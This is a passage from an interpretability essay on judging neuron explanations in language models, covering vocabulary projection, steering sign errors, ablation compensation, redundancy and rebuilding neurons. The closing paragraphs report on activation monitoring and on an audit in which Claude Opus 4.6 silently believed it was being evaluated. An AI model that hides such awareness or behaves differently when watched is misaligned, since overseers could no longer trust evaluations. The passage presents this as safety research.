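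None of the labels mention this role, but some come close. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes when the answer ends in 7. According to its label, it fires on years in text about US presidents or historical timelines. In its two examples, 2017 and 1797, the highlighted part is the first three digits, just before the 7. The neuron may promote numbers that end in 7, with years dominating its examples because the corpus contained many more years than sums. Arora and colleagues don't report a vocabulary projection, but it would be a quick test, since layer 28 of 32 is late enough for projections to be fairly reliable. If "7", "17" and "27" came out on top, the weights would show an effect on the output that the examples missed.

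A circuit for verb agreement shows that the problem isn't always in the examples. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, which is part of the circuit, has a label about words for qualities or categories. When Arora and colleagues read the neuron's examples, which included "ADCs", "EVs" and a plural Russian adjective, they saw plural nouns in several languages. They knew that the task was about singular and plural, which helped them see the pattern but also made it easier to see one that isn't there. Testing the neuron on new sentences that differ only in number would show whether it responds to plurals.

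### Looking at what comes next

The trigger for the neuron for sums that end in 7 is hard to see because the relevant fact is in the next token. This may be a common reason why top-activating examples are puzzling. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a language model neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated excerpts, it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool used to judge the excerpts had processed only the text before the activation.

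*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an even simpler example. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" on both a question about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its triggers. Choi and colleagues' label for it doesn't mention the name.

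Steering this neuron could also give a misleading result. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so on real text it *subtracts* its output vector. Forcing it to a high positive activation would push the model away from "John", so an output test that steers in only one direction would give the wrong answer. Checking the activation's sign on real text first would prevent this error.

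Shone and Dunlap sampled many cases and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. They read the output vectors with the J-lens instead of a plain vocabulary projection. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes in a layer over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Averaging should help with vectors from early and middle layers, where the plain projection is unreliable. But it also makes the readings depend on text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey warn that some positions add a lot of noise to the average.

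### When other neurons make up the difference

A well-known weakness of ablation is that the rest of the network may compensate for the missing neuron. Suppose a neuron in a later layer than the toy neuron switches on whenever b's logit is higher than usual and removes 80% of the excess. On text with B alone, ablating the toy neuron first raises b's logit by 1. The later neuron then removes 0.8, so the final logit rises by only 0.2. Someone who measured this would conclude that the toy neuron hardly matters, although its direct effect is exactly the one calculated from its weights.

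The four experiments differ in how much this affects them:

| Experiment | With the compensating neuron | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New text | Unaffected | Later layers can't change the toy neuron's own activation on a given text |
| Ablation | Shows 0.2 instead of 1 | The later neuron removes most of the rise |
| Swap to a lower activation | Shows too small an effect | Same reason |
| Swap to a higher activation, or steering upwards | Shows the full effect | b's logit falls, and the later neuron responds only to a rise |

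A later neuron that counteracted changes in both directions would weaken the last row too. One remedy is to hold the later neurons at their original activations during the ablation, so that they can't respond. In the example, b's logit then rises by the full 1. Another is to ablate both neurons together. A third is to calculate the direct effect, which is the activation times the dot product of the output vector with b's unembedding vector, and compare it with the measured total effect. A large gap between the two is a sign of compensation, or of an effect that runs through other neurons.

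Redundancy looks similar to compensation but has a different cause. Suppose three neurons each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, which leads the runner-up by 1.5. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 0.5, so the answer stays the same even though the other neurons haven't compensated. Removing two changes the answer. Measuring the logits would reveal each neuron's contribution, which looking only at the top answer hides. Redundancy could be why Arora and colleagues saw no change in the top answer when they steered the "state" group. It also fits with Shone and Dunlap usually having to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

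A large effect from ablating a neuron is good evidence that the neuron matters on the text tested, but a small effect is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Rebuilding a neuron from its explanation

All four experiments start with the trained neuron and change something. A harder test is to replace the neuron with a new one built from the explanation alone. If the explanation left out anything important, the new neuron would behave differently.

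For the toy neuron, "mainly A" might become max(0, 3A − 1). This copy gives the correct output on A alone but outputs zero on B alone, so on the corpus with 10 tokens of A and 100 of B it would miss 100 of 110 firings. Running the copy makes the error obvious, but it is easy to miss in the description "mainly A."

The hand-built copies of InceptionV1's curve detectors, described earlier, passed this test, which is the strongest confirmation so far of an account that came from weights. Ablating a neuron can show that it matters, but rebuilding it shows that the stated mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour. The test can't rule out that the original neurons also do something else. Curves are also an unusually favourable case, because a picture of the weights looks like a curve.

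In the same image model, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in 2019 whose connections seemed to spread it over a set of dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the network storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and the circuit became a standard example. In his 2026 essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads that combination. They had described the connections correctly but got their purpose wrong, because whether a feature is stored for later use depends on what later neurons do with it.

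No one seems to have studied neurons in language models as completely as the curve detectors. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's ablation score, but it reconstructs only what activates the neuron.

### Practice at the end of 2026

Researchers who want to use neurons now tend to combine the sources of evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their top-activating passages, their automated labels and the J-lens readings of their outputs. These neurons steered models about as well as methods that need training. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are predictable and have concise descriptions. They tested descriptions in four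 ways, including simulation and the synthesis of new inputs.

How far this can go is disputed. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, though he says the figure depends on where one draws the line for weak activations. Even if he is right, there may be too many neurons to combine into an account of what a model is doing. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

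Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of models. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to split models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Lindsey writes that the growth of unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring of models' internal activations.

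*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that puts activations into words. One language model turns a residual stream vector into a passage of text, and a second turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the second vector is close to the first. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

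This method describes everything the model represents at one token, rather than one unit's behavior across all text, and it doesn't identify which weights produced the vector. But its design is close to OpenAI's explainer and simulator, and it has the same weakness. The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so training doesn't require the text to be true or to mean to a person what it means to the second model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings independently, with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.
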